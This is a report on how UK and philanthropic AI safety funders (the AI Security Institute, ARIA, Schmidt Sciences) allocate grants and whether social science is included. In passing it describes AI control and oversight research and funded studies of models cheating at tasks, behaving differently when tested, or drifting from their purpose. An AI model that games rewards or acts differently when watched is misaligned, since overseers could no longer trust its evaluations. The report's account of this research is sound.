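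Little is known about which projects won funding. In March 2025 the government promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks. The funding database Granted AI reproduces the Institute's later grants page, which describes the fund as closed and lists no winners.

One award that very likely came from this strand went to Trinity College Dublin. The university's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025) names the Institute as the funder but not the scheme, though the subject closely matches emotional dependence. The team, led by Maribeth Rauh, is studying how AI companion apps use deceptive design, how their chatbots keep people talking and make them dependent, and what the apps do with the personal data they collect. It planned to publish a report in 2026 for policymakers, regulators and consumer protection bodies.

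Under the five-class rule the project counts as evaluation, because it succeeds if the team can show what the apps do to their users. It also raises a distributive question, since the university mentions commercial incentives and the "monetisation of relationships", and a company that earns more as its customers become lonelier gains at their expense.

The award is good evidence against a crude version of the hypothesis, because the Institute paid an accountability laboratory to investigate AI companies' business practices nine months after it had supposedly turned away from such concerns. The study's form does fit a milder version. The researchers are examining design choices, conversations and data practices, which they can document, but this evidence can't establish whether an app's makers owe a dependent user anything. It is impossible to judge how well one award represents the strand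 without the rest of the list.

### The Alignment Project

The Institute opened its largest fund on 30 July 2025, with a total of £15 million according to the UK government's launch listing, *The Alignment Project*. Grants would range from £50,000 to £1 million. Winners could also get free computing from Amazon Web Services and, if they had a commercial idea, investment from private funders.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two goals. The first is to find ways to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them. This is the problem of control, which includes monitoring systems and restricting what they can do. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

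Both goals call for technical methods, but alignment also raises a political question, because someone has to decide whose intentions count. Suppose a warehouse company installs an AI manager that does exactly what the company wants and drives the staff to exhaustion. The company and its staff would disagree about whether the system was aligned. The Institute avoided this difficulty by limiting its goals to preventing actions that threaten everyone, such as an attack on a power station, which few people want. That was a sensible way to get research started, but a political theorist who wanted to study the warehouse case would have struggled to fit the work within those goals.

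At its launch, the coalition behind the fund included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and two smaller funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined later. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company in the coalition could have used criteria other than the published ones.

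Those published criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the ability of the team to deliver. Under usefulness, the Institute told applicants to consider how their research met the needs of industry or regulators. Users, workers and the general public are missing from that sentence. (They may benefit from safer systems, of course, but applicants did not have to show how.)

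Shortlisted applicants again had a Research Sponsor, this time for four weeks. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the finished proposals, so no sponsor judged a proposal they had helped to write. This protects fairness between applicants, but the sponsors had already helped to shape what the proposals contained. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, staff from its alignment team could continue helping to shape the projects after the award.

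Researchers had six weeks from the launch to submit an expression of interest, and the Institute planned to finish the first screening a week after the deadline. People who already worked on alignment could meet that deadline easily, but those from other fields had only August to learn the subject, find a collaborator and draft an idea.

### The first round of awards

The government announced the results in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in India. It reported grants to 60 projects in eight countries and a fund that had grown to more than £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology listed the funders and the advisory board in its announcement, but not the projects.

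In *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, an article for Granted AI, Griffin (2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. These figures deserve some caution because the government's announcement does not include them and Griffin still uses the Institute's old name a year after it changed. If they are right, about 7.5 per cent of applicants won funding, slightly more than in the systemic grants. The average award was about £450,000, more than twice the largest possible systemic grant.

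A few projects are public. Griffin mentions "Scientist AI", from LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. Two Canadian awards went to researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) reports that Linglong Kong will test a statistical method for correcting a model's behaviour while it is in use, in case it learns to cheat at its tasks or drifts from its original purpose. Bei Jiang's evaluation project will estimate how often large language models fail in rare ways that ordinary tests miss, using statistical tools for rare events from other fields. Each received $165,000 for a year, with the option of a second, through a Canadian programme that belongs to the coalition.

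### How economists and cognitive scientists came in

The Institute also wanted researchers from outside computer science. It arranged its agenda as sets of questions for different disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggested that readers go straight to their own field. It attributed the longer entries for some fields to where it and its collaborators had worked so far. In the launch listing, the government invited people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

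This passage is the clearest statement in the Institute's three calls that a funder wanted to move researchers from one subject to another.

Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, is an advocate for cognitive scientists on the project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute quotes him on the project's home page as hoping that the study of human intelligence can guide the development of aligned AI and help people anticipate how AI will change human thinking. Most of the other advisers are computer scientists, and none of the seven holds a post in economics, law or political science. Two of the computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the project for seeking provable guarantees.

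Griffin counts economics and cognitive science among the fields of the winning projects, but the government has not published their research questions. The two goals suggest what each discipline could offer. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when one person hires another and cannot see everything he does. A shop owner who can't watch her salesman all day may pay him a commission and then find that he pushes customers to buy things they will return. People who train AI systems face a similar problem, because rewarding the answers they can see may encourage a system to produce answers that only look good. An economist could try to work out which rewards make honesty the better strategy.

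A cognitive scientist could study the people who supervise. Reviewers get tired, and many trust a fluent answer more than a clumsy one. An experiment might measure how often they miss a system's mistake when the system also gives a confident explanation, and whether a second system arguing the opposite helps them catch it.

Both projects would bring real expertise to alignment, but neither would examine who gains from AI. A count by university department can therefore mislead. If the Alignment Project funded ten economists, it would look broad in a table of disciplines, but under the five-class rule nearly all their projects would probably count as technical methods or evaluation. Most of the questions economists ask about AI would still be left out.

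This funding has probably not reduced research on income and market power by much so far. The theorists who work on incentives are mostly not the people who study wages, and 60 projects across eight countries can't involve many economists. The effect may be stronger later, as doctoral students learn to think of AI as an incentive problem and build careers on it.

### The second round

The Alignment Project's second round was due in summer 2026, but by August the Institute had changed the notice on the project's website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run further academic grant programmes and told researchers to watch its grants page.

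The Institute gave no reason for stopping the fund and did not name a replacement. Granted AI's copy of the grants page shows all three programmes closed to applications, so at that point the Institute had no open fund for academics in any subject. Computer scientists who had spent the spring preparing alignment proposals were in much the same position as sociologists who had waited for the second phase of the systemic grants. The closure of a technical fund is slight evidence against the idea that the Institute cut off research on institutions because it preferred technical work.

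### How do the three funds compare?

| Fund | Opened | Announced money | Known awards | Grant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million for the first phase, £8.5 million in all | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | No full list | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | About 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |

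Of the three programmes, only the systemic grants were designed mainly for research on institutions and society. Their first phase accounts for £4 million of £36 million, or about 11 per cent. Including the full £8.5 million raises their share to about 21 per cent of £40.5 million. The lower figure is closer to what researchers received, because the second phase never opened as a public call. The Alignment Project has at least two-thirds of the money on either count.

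Much of that money came from other organisations, however. OpenAI's £5.6 million could not have funded a study of trade unions, and some or all of the Canadian grants may have come from the Canadian partner's own budget. Without the OpenAI money, the systemic grants rise to 13–24 per cent of the total. If the Alignment Project is counted at its original £15 million, which also included partners' contributions, they rise to 17–30 per cent.

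The AI Security Institute has not published its own share of the Alignment Project's funding. A page about its organisation lists more than £15 million in grant funding. If this covers all three programmes, the Institute may have put as little as £6 million into the Alignment Project, and the first phase of the systemic grants would be about a quarter of its own grant spending. But the figure may be the launch total of the Alignment Project, in which case the Institute's share cannot be worked out from it.

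Whether the Alignment Project displaced anything also depends on whose money it spent. OpenAI's contribution was extra money for research. The share of the £27 million that matters for displacement is the Institute's own, which could have gone to a second phase of the systemic grants.

Counting the resilience strand of the Challenge Fund raises the share of money that went to research on society. If a quarter of the fund's £5 million went to that strand, the share would be between 15 and 24 per cent of the total. Even if all of it did, the share would be between 25 and 33 per cent. However, only half of the 20 systemic projects were mainly about the safety of organisations and sectors. If their grants were of average size, they received around £2 million, or less than 6 per cent of the £36 million.

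Most of the money went to making models safer, whichever assumptions are used, but it's harder to say that the renaming was the cause. The Challenge Fund opened 19 days after the Munich speech, with an application process and four priorities already in place. No government body designs a fund that quickly, so the priorities must have been largely settled while the Institute still had "Safety" in its name. The systemic grants look more like the exception, since with them the Institute briefly paid for work outside its speciality of testing models.

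### The extra £120 million

In October 2026, a few days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, more than the value of all the Institute's grant programmes put together. That is half the £240 million the Institute received in the government's 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The Institute's new money came amid concern about cybersecurity. The Straits Times reported that in the weeks before the Budget, AI models had uncovered serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on, and that governments and companies had taken sites offline as a precaution. The government grouped the Institute's money with a laboratory to detect biological threats and several cyber-defence programmes. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit that will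 investigate AI agents that go out of control. It also lists a £25 million "AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund", which has nearly the same name as the Institute's own fund but is meant to support British innovation in cyber-defence.

The £120 million will support the Institute's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. None of these reports mentions a share for universities. Research on AI's economic impact gets a separate £23 million in the same package, according to UA.News's *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*.

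The Institute said in August that it expected to run more academic grant programmes, which is the best sign that academics will receive some of the £120 million. A tenth of that sum would pay for a fund larger than the systemic grants at their full planned size, but the Institute has not yet announced a new call or its subject.

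## What place did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme give to social science?

ARIA supports the Alignment Project and a joint call on systems of many AI agents, and also runs its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Most of the programme is mathematics and software, but ARIA set aside one small part, Technical Area 1.4, for economists, lawyers and political scientists. Most of the projects it chose for that part concern who should make decisions about AI.

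### How the gatekeeper works

When it advertised the grants, ARIA said it wanted AI to carry safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. For example, if a company wanted an AI system to decide which power stations to run each hour, its engineers would write a world model, a mathematical description of the grid that includes how demand moves with the weather, how often lines fail and how quickly each station can start. They would also write a safety specification, which sets out safety requirements in the same mathematical language, such as keeping the chance of a blackout in any year below one in a thousand.

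An AI system then proposes a schedule and searches for a proof that, in the world model, the schedule meets the specification. A small, simple program checks the proof. ARIA calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper", which lets another AI system act only if the proof holds.

The method works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The AI may search for a proof in ways nobody understands, but the company doesn't have to trust it because a wrong proof fails the check. The company still has to trust the model and the specification. If the engineers forgot that a drought can shut a power station by lowering the river that cools it, the power may still fail even though the proof is valid.

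Mathematics also can't settle whether one in a thousand is the right number. A factory with its own generator might accept more blackouts in return for cheaper power, but a woman on a home ventilator would not. ARIA saw this problem early. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, a message to a mailing list on social choice and AI, Heitzig (2024) reported that the programme's first thesis named social choice theory, the mathematics of combining preferences, as part of its method. He added that the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had told him he wanted to work with the social choice community.

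### What ARIA asked social scientists to do

ARIA opened the call for Technical Area 1.4 in October 2024, with £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months. That is about 6 per cent of the programme's budget. A second phase, expected around late 2026, would have added £1 million to study the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society, bringing the share to 7.5 per cent.

ARIA gave a political reason for spending the money. It wanted people to develop and govern Safeguarded AI in legitimate ways, "through public, representative input", and its reading list included a paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar with "Power and AI" in its title. Applicants could propose ways for the public to deliberate about acceptable risk, rules for bargaining when people's goals cannot be reconciled, or ways to make companies that develop such systems weigh the harm they might do to outsiders.

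ARIA hoped to turn such questions into something engineers could use. For example, it asked how to find out what societal risk curve the public would want for AI. Regulators of nuclear plants and aviation draw these curves to plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. A curve might allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years, but one with 1,000 or more deaths only once in ten million years. A gatekeeper could check a plan against the curve the public wanted.

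The call was also open to work on distribution. ARIA proposed insuring particular occupations against unemployment, and wanted applicants to develop such schemes far enough for insurers or pension funds to adopt them. A proposal only to study which occupations would lose out would not have been enough.

ARIA expected projects to influence the programme through four kinds of output: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making processes that an organisation could write into its bylaws, and "crystallised philosophical or strategic insights". Lawyers could fit their work under the third kind and political theorists under the fourth. Sociologists who do fieldwork had a harder time, because a year of watching how engineers at a grid company handle risk doesn't directly produce any of the four.

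Proposals could be no longer than four pages, and one of the criteria was "deep problem knowledge". These requirements favoured people who already worked on the subject, as did the short deadlines in the AI Security Institute's funds.

### The six projects

ARIA funded six teams, the most the call allowed, and described them as coming from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. The table sorts them into the same five classes used for the systemic grants.

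| Project (some titles shortened) | Leads and organisations | Class | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | Political | Technical |
| AI-enabled Governance Models | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Political | Organisations and sectors |
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | Markus Brill, Warwick | Political | Technical |
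| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Political | Technical |
| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Technical | Political |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA Helmholtz Center | Technical | – |

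A law-following AI obeys the law even when its user doesn't want it to. For example, it would refuse a landlord's instruction to turn away every tenant of a certain religion. The project counts as political because it limits what owners may do with their systems, though it would also take technical work to build systems that refuse.

Petropoulos's project is about how organisations that develop advanced AI should make decisions that could harm people outside them. ARIA had in mind as a user a non-profit that it planned to fund to do the programme's machine learning. ARIA's call invited social scientists to test the non-profit's governance by playing out how it might fail.

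Berrang, Giacobbe and Zhang work on how a company that has proved its system meets a safety standard could show this to a regulator without handing over the system. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and the title of the team's project suggests a similar aim for AI safety. Of the six projects, theirs has the least to do with social science. Giacobbe also leads one of the 22 projects in the programme's mathematical theory strand, according to ARIA's list.

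Edelman and Lowe's project is the only one whose title states an aim to influence what researchers study. Its aim, field building, means drawing researchers into a subject, in this case the mathematical modelling of societies. The project therefore succeeds only if some people study what they otherwise wouldn't have. ARIA has not published how many people did so.

Brill's and Ovadya's projects both address how a group of people should choose a safety specification, and they answer in very different ways.

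Four of the six projects in Technical Area 1.4 are mainly political, compared with none of the AI Security Institute's 20 systemic grants. This is good evidence against the hypothesis, though it depends partly on how the projects are sorted. Someone who gave more weight to methods could class O'Keefe's, Brill's and Ovadya's projects as technical, which would leave one political project. No project is mainly distributive on any reading, although ARIA had asked for proposals on how to share the benefits of automation.

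The six awards averaged about £570,000, nearly three times the maximum for a systemic grant. Only two of the six teams have leads at universities, and the other four are based at independent institutes and foundations. Much of the £3.4 million therefore paid for work on political questions outside universities.

### When a dispute over risk becomes a voting problem

Majority voting can give a group inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a town must choose between a cheap power supply with frequent blackouts, a middling one, and an expensive, safe one that almost never fails. A third of the voters, mostly households, prefer cheap to middling and middling to safe. Another third, the shopkeepers, prefer middling to safe and safe to cheap. The last third depend on the hospital and prefer the safe supply, but their second choice is the cheap one, because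 they could spend the savings on generators. Two-thirds of the town then prefer cheap to middling, two-thirds prefer middling to safe, and two-thirds prefer safe to cheap, so a majority will prefer another option whatever the town chooses.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which ARIA cited in its call, gives cycles like this as one example of how naive ways of combining preferences go wrong. It also notes that computer scientists had studied social choice for many years, but little work had yet connected the theory to modern AI systems.

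Brill's team has since made that connection for disputes over risk. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which Brill co-wrote, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to at all, and leave the final choice among those to somebody else. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. An option can be excluded for three reasons: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

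In the basic version of the minority protection, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. Small groups can therefore block only the options they like least, while larger groups can block more.

For example, 100 residents might vote on ten rules for sharing out electricity in a shortage. Thirty of them live in a village at the end of the line. They all rank the rules the same way and accept only their three favourites, while the other 70 residents accept all ten. If a rule needs only majority support, all ten pass, including the two that always cut off the village first. With the basic veto, the villagers can block any rule if they prefer more than 70 per cent of the ten rules to it, which lets them block the two they rank lowest.

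Dong and colleagues recommend a stronger version, which measures a group against the number of people who accept the option, not the whole electorate. The villagers' share becomes 30/70, or about 43 per cent. They can now block a rule if they prefer 57 per cent of the options to it, which lets them block their four worst. This version also guarantees that at least half the voters accept every rule that passes. Dong and colleagues then add a test for clearly better options, which keeps only the rules that everyone accepts, if there are any. The villagers' three favourites pass this test, and the other seven rules are dropped.

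The researchers tested the methods on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question, and another contains 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive a donated kidney. A plain majority test admitted an option that a disapproving group could have vetoed in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The basic veto alone admitted an option that fewer than half the voters accepted in 52 of the AI cases and all of the kidney cases. The stronger veto avoided both faults, as its proofs guarantee, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler methods fail. The team worked out which kidney recipients each person would accept from the weights that person gave to eight features, so the kidney cases are simulations, not records of group decisions.

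Stating the problem mathematically lets an official who rejects an option point to the group that blocked it, and lets a citizen check the working. It also exposes conflicts between principles that a public consultation might obscure. If two halves of a town rank ten rules in exactly opposite orders and each accepts only its own top five, the basic veto leaves the two rules in the middle, but the stronger veto blocks all ten. Protecting everyone then leaves the company without a decision on how to run the grid that evening.

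The method takes the voters and the list of options as given, though much of the politics lies in choosing them. Because the veto covers a share of the list, whoever writes the list can weaken the veto by adding similar options. Suppose the grid company adds ten slight variations on the rules that cut off the village first, so that 12 of the 20 rules do so. With the basic veto, the villagers can block five, and seven survive. The test for clearly better options would still protect the villagers if everyone accepted another rule, but a company that wrote the list could leave that rule out.

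A veto also records only that somebody finds an option unacceptable, not how much it would hurt them. A villager who would lose a freezer of food has the same say as one who would die. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and leave the effects of untruthful answers to future work. That matters here because, once any rule has everyone's approval, a single resident can remove any other rule by calling it unacceptable. Residents don't vote on whether a private company should hand the grid to an AI system unless somebody lists that as an option.

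### Deliberation as the alternative

Ovadya's foundation designs processes in which members of the public discuss safety specifications before anyone writes them in mathematical form. Social choice theory takes preferences as given, but people who deliberate can change theirs. A city resident who accepted all ten rules might reject two of them after an evening's discussion with a villager who uses a ventilator. The group might also propose an eleventh rule, such as paying for batteries in the village, which would partly solve the problem of who writes the list.

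Organisers of a deliberation can influence its outcome through their choice of participants, experts and question. They also have to turn the group's conclusions into numbers, a step that the social choice team largely avoids. If 50 people agree that "no village should be without power for long", an engineer who decides that "long" means six hours has made a decision that the group thought was its own. The two teams could work together on this step, using deliberation to produce the options and a voting rule to choose among the possible numbers.

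Ovadya was already working on such questions before ARIA's awards. He co-wrote *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), which offers a shared scale for judging how mature a collective process for making decisions about AI is. Organisations can use the scale's levels as milestones.

In the Warwick project, too, ARIA seems to have selected existing research more than it steered researchers in a new direction. Heitzig, who had told the mailing list about ARIA's plans, later joined Brill's team, as did Davide Grossi, whose research programme on digital democracy is on the reading list in ARIA's call. This was not improper, since ARIA wanted people who knew the field and ran an open competition, but it means ARIA was paying a community that had already begun to apply social choice to AI to continue that work.

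### The change of course in November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, more than five times the budget for social science, to the non-profit that would do the programme's machine learning. It funded up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months, then cancelled the award shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple explained why ARIA decided not to spend the £18 million in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had done better than he expected, so he thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills ARIA had meant to pay for. He told a colleague that he would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. The decision was a sensible way to avoid wasting the money, and ARIA is independent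 so that it can make such decisions. But a handful of ARIA staff appear to have made it among themselves, in a programme that was paying researchers to study how the public could take part in decisions about AI.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, was its director. In the revised thesis, ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs, partly because it thought countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme would now focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

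ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity call the same month. It argued that AI was making attacks cheaper, and that attackers have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders must fix them all. A proof that a program never departs from its intended behaviour rules out whole classes of vulnerabilities. Three to six teams would each receive about £2.5–3.5 million to build software with such proofs, and another team would try to break it. One of those grants could equal the whole budget of Technical Area 1.4.

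The change left social scientists in the programme with less to do. The governance project lost the organisation ARIA had expected to be its first user, though other AI developers could still adopt the project's models. Specifications for security software are also less contentious than those for a power grid, where people disagree about who should lose power first. ARIA still hopes to take its tools into energy, transport and medicine later, where such disputes would return.

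ARIA chose to tackle the part of cybersecurity that involves people least. It limited the call to attacks on code, and excluded badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, and attacks that depend on deceiving people, such as phishing. ARIA cites estimates that attacks on code account for only 30–40 per cent of losses. It reasons that if proofs deal with those attacks, defenders can concentrate on other threats, but the call doesn't fund research on them.

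### What became of Technical Area 1.4?

ARIA kept the social science strand when it rewrote the programme. Under the revised thesis, Technical Area 1.4 will have succeeded if specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection" and if institutions have the accountability to act on them. This standard is at least as demanding as anything in the original call.

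The list of topics did change. ARIA kept the topic of combining preferences and added the question of how proofs can pass between organisations without exposing private information, which is close to the Birmingham project. The governance of AI developers no longer has its own heading. In 2024 ARIA wanted benefits "justly redistributed" and named unemployment as a risk. In 2026 it asked how to make benefits "broadly shared" and no longer mentioned unemployment. The newer goal is weaker, because benefits can be broadly shared and still go mostly to the owners of the software.

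The published results come mainly from the mathematicians. Besides the paper on consent, ARIA funded *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) and *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026). The second paper's acknowledgements name Brill's project. A lottery in these papers is a choice with uncertain results, such as a grid schedule with a small chance of a blackout, and both papers study how to find acceptable lotteries by asking people questions. One author of the later paper also had two EPSRC grants, so the paper can't be credited to ARIA alone.

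Such papers are quick to publish, and the other teams may have produced bylaws, legal analysis or public events that are harder to find. ARIA's own test was whether projects would shape the design of Safeguarded AI. The revised thesis shows a faint sign of this. It came out a month after the first paper on lotteries and mentions the problem of combining preferences from incomplete information. But ARIA may have got the idea elsewhere, or suggested it to the team.

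The £1 million second phase had not opened by early December 2026, around the time ARIA had expected it to. ARIA's programme page then listed the 2024 call as archived and invited applications only for cybersecurity. The revised thesis does not mention a second phase and describes Technical Area 1, which includes the social science strand, as "fully funded". ARIA has not announced a cancellation, but the money has probably gone elsewhere or will pay for something smaller.

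The phase reserved for effects on society was the most likely to cover who gains and who loses. Its absence may reflect a preference for technical work. Alternatively, there may be little to study yet, because ARIA planned to begin the phase once the technology had taken shape and then narrowed the first applications to security software. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so a study as long as the first phase's 18 months would have had to start by the middle of 2026.

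## What does Schmidt Sciences fund under the name of AI safety?

Unlike ARIA, Schmidt Sciences reserved no part of its AI safety programme for social scientists. *SAFE-AI* (2024), the draft research agenda for its first call, excluded "non-technical aspects of AI safety, including ethics, policy, and governance research". It described these as "hugely important issues" and left them to separate grants "by us and others". It is harder to find out whether Schmidt Sciences funded this research elsewhere.

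### The first call

Schmidt Sciences wanted to know why tests of language models predict the models' behaviour so poorly. Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A high score may mean only that the company trained its model on data that included the test questions, a problem called contamination. If a model gets 95 per cent in a medical exam that has been online for years, a hospital learns little about how it would handle new patients. Schmidt Sciences asked how to detect contamination, whether results from small models also hold for large ones, and whether one model can fairly grade another.

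The agenda also included applied work on benchmarks for weaknesses, such as inaccuracy and poor privacy protection, that keep schools and hospitals from using language models more. This resembles the British ministers' argument that safety research would speed up adoption.

Schmidt Sciences excluded five areas: governance, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), new methods for making models safer, catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and conventional formal verification by mathematical proof. It gave ARIA's plans to fund formal verification as one reason for excluding it, but named no other funder for governance.

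*Call for Proposals* (Jean-Charles, 2024) advertised the Schmidt Sciences call to computing researchers on the blog of an American consortium eight days before the deadline, and told applicants that proposals should build on their existing work. That requirement favours funding researchers who already do relevant work over changing what researchers work on. But Schmidt Sciences also wanted to "grow the technical AI safety academic community", which requires some people to move into the field.

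### Sorting the first 47 projects

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about the technology. Since it funded both, Schmidt Sciences probably did not choose recipients by their opinions about how dangerous AI is. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, provided computing power, and OpenAI provided access to its models.

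In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences issued a second call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), on models that use extra computing power to work through a problem in steps before answering. It offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months and excluded "Policy, regulatory, and governance frameworks". It also excluded guidelines that only concerned how organisations should act, so a study like Carl Macrae's on learning from AI incidents, which the AI Security Institute funded, would not have qualified.

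Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the titles of the 27 projects and of 20 from the second call. The table sorts them by the five-class rule.

| Class | First call | Second call | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and measurement | 17 | 9 | Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models |
| Technical methods | 10 | 11 | Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses |
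| Safety of organisations and sectors | 0 | 0 | – |
| Political | 0 | 0 | – |
| Distributive | 0 | 0 | – |

(A Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being watched. A model may behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it.)

The split between evaluation and technical methods is rough. Four of the titles counted as evaluation mention both measuring a fault and reducing it, and moving them would leave 22 projects on evaluation and 25 on technical methods. The counts of zero are more certain. The projects closest to the political class are two on moral reasoning, one of them called "Utility Engineering and Moral Scaffolding for Safer Reasoning Models". Whose morals a model should follow is a political question, but both titles describe building something into a model.

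Schmidt Sciences seems to have applied some of its other exclusions loosely. Its first round included "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", although the draft agenda had put cybersecurity capabilities out of scope, and "Formal Verification of Software". Neither is a clear breach, because the agenda was a draft and the short titles give little detail. Still, some technical projects near the boundary were funded, while no governance project is evident from the titles. Few governance researchers may have applied, since the agenda excluded their work.

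A later award of $300,000 went to Aylin Caliskan, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. It funds her study of "motivated reasoning" in language models, the tendency to argue towards a conclusion one already favours. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), she wants to make models' reasoning more accurate, transparent and fair. The project counts as evaluation despite her policy role, so a researcher's affiliation is not a reliable guide to what her grant funds.

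### The 2026 call

Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme is now called Science of Trustworthy AI. Its 2026 call, which closed on 17 May, offered grants for one to three years in two tiers, below and above $1 million. The upper tier goes to $5 million or more, at least ten times the maximum in the 2025 call. The call's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, groups its questions under three aims.

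The first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment. Schmidt Sciences asked how to measure it, why it arises, and which early signs predict it as models become more capable. Misalignment can arise because the stated objective is wrong. For example, a company that rewards a customer-service model for short calls may get a model that hangs up on people. It can also arise when several behaviours satisfy the objective equally well in training. If every customer in the training data was right, a model that tells the truth and a model that agrees with everybody would earn the same reward, and the company would not find out which one it had until a customer was wrong.

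Under the second aim, researchers would develop measurements and interventions that still work in new conditions. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its results match what happens later. A test of honesty might lack both if the model has only learned to recognise questions about honesty. Schmidt Sciences also wanted estimates of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, and training methods that change what a model learns as well as what it outputs.

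Much of the money under this aim is for finding out whether evaluations deserve the trust that companies and governments put in them. Schmidt Sciences told applicants that proposals often fail because they offer a new benchmark without a credible argument that it is valid. A scholar who suspects that AI testing has become a formality could have received funding, provided that she planned to check her suspicion by experiment.

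The third aim is to oversee systems that are better at a task than the people in charge of them. If an AI system writes 100,000 lines of code overnight, an engineer can't read it all. She might break the work into small pieces and have a weaker, trusted model check each one, or have two strong models debate whether the code is safe and judge the debate herself. Most work on these methods had been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wanted experiments on when they fail. This aim also covers risks that appear when AI systems interact.

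Staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on scientific quality and on whether the team had "relevant technical expertise", and they favored collaborations between several laboratories. For the larger tier, they gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus of the lead researcher's work. A winner of one of these larger grants may well drop other subjects for up to three years, so the larger tier can influence research more than the earlier, smaller grants could.

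Research offices at two Israeli universities circulated the call under technical fields. Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* lists it under engineering and exact sciences, and Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* lists it under exact sciences alone.

Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions in the summer of 2026. In mid-November, the news list on its home page included awards for fellowships, climate models and the humanities, but none from this call. The list is selective, so the winners may already have been told. Until Schmidt Sciences publishes their names, the 2026 call is evidence only of what it wanted to fund.

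### What could a scholar of law or politics have proposed?

Schmidt Sciences listed "Policy and AI governance" as out of scope, along with research on fairness, accountability and bias that was not tied to the agenda's questions. It also acknowledged drawing on other disciplines, comparing misalignment to the economic problem of hiring people one can't monitor and to the incompleteness of legal contracts.

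The comparison with contracts gave lawyers their best opportunity to contribute. No contract covers every event, so courts have to fill the gaps. If a caterer agrees to serve lunch at a conference that then moves online, a judge may have to work out what the two sides would have agreed had they foreseen the move. Written instructions for a model leave similar gaps, and Schmidt Sciences asked how models could act sensibly when the right course is ambiguous. A contract lawyer and a computer scientist could have written several rules of interpretation, trained a model on each, and tested which gave the best results in disputes the model had never seen.

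Another of the questions was how much evidence justifies relying on a safety test and what would show that relying on it was a mistake. An expert on the law of evidence could have worked on this question. Courts and drug regulators have long experience with both parts of it.

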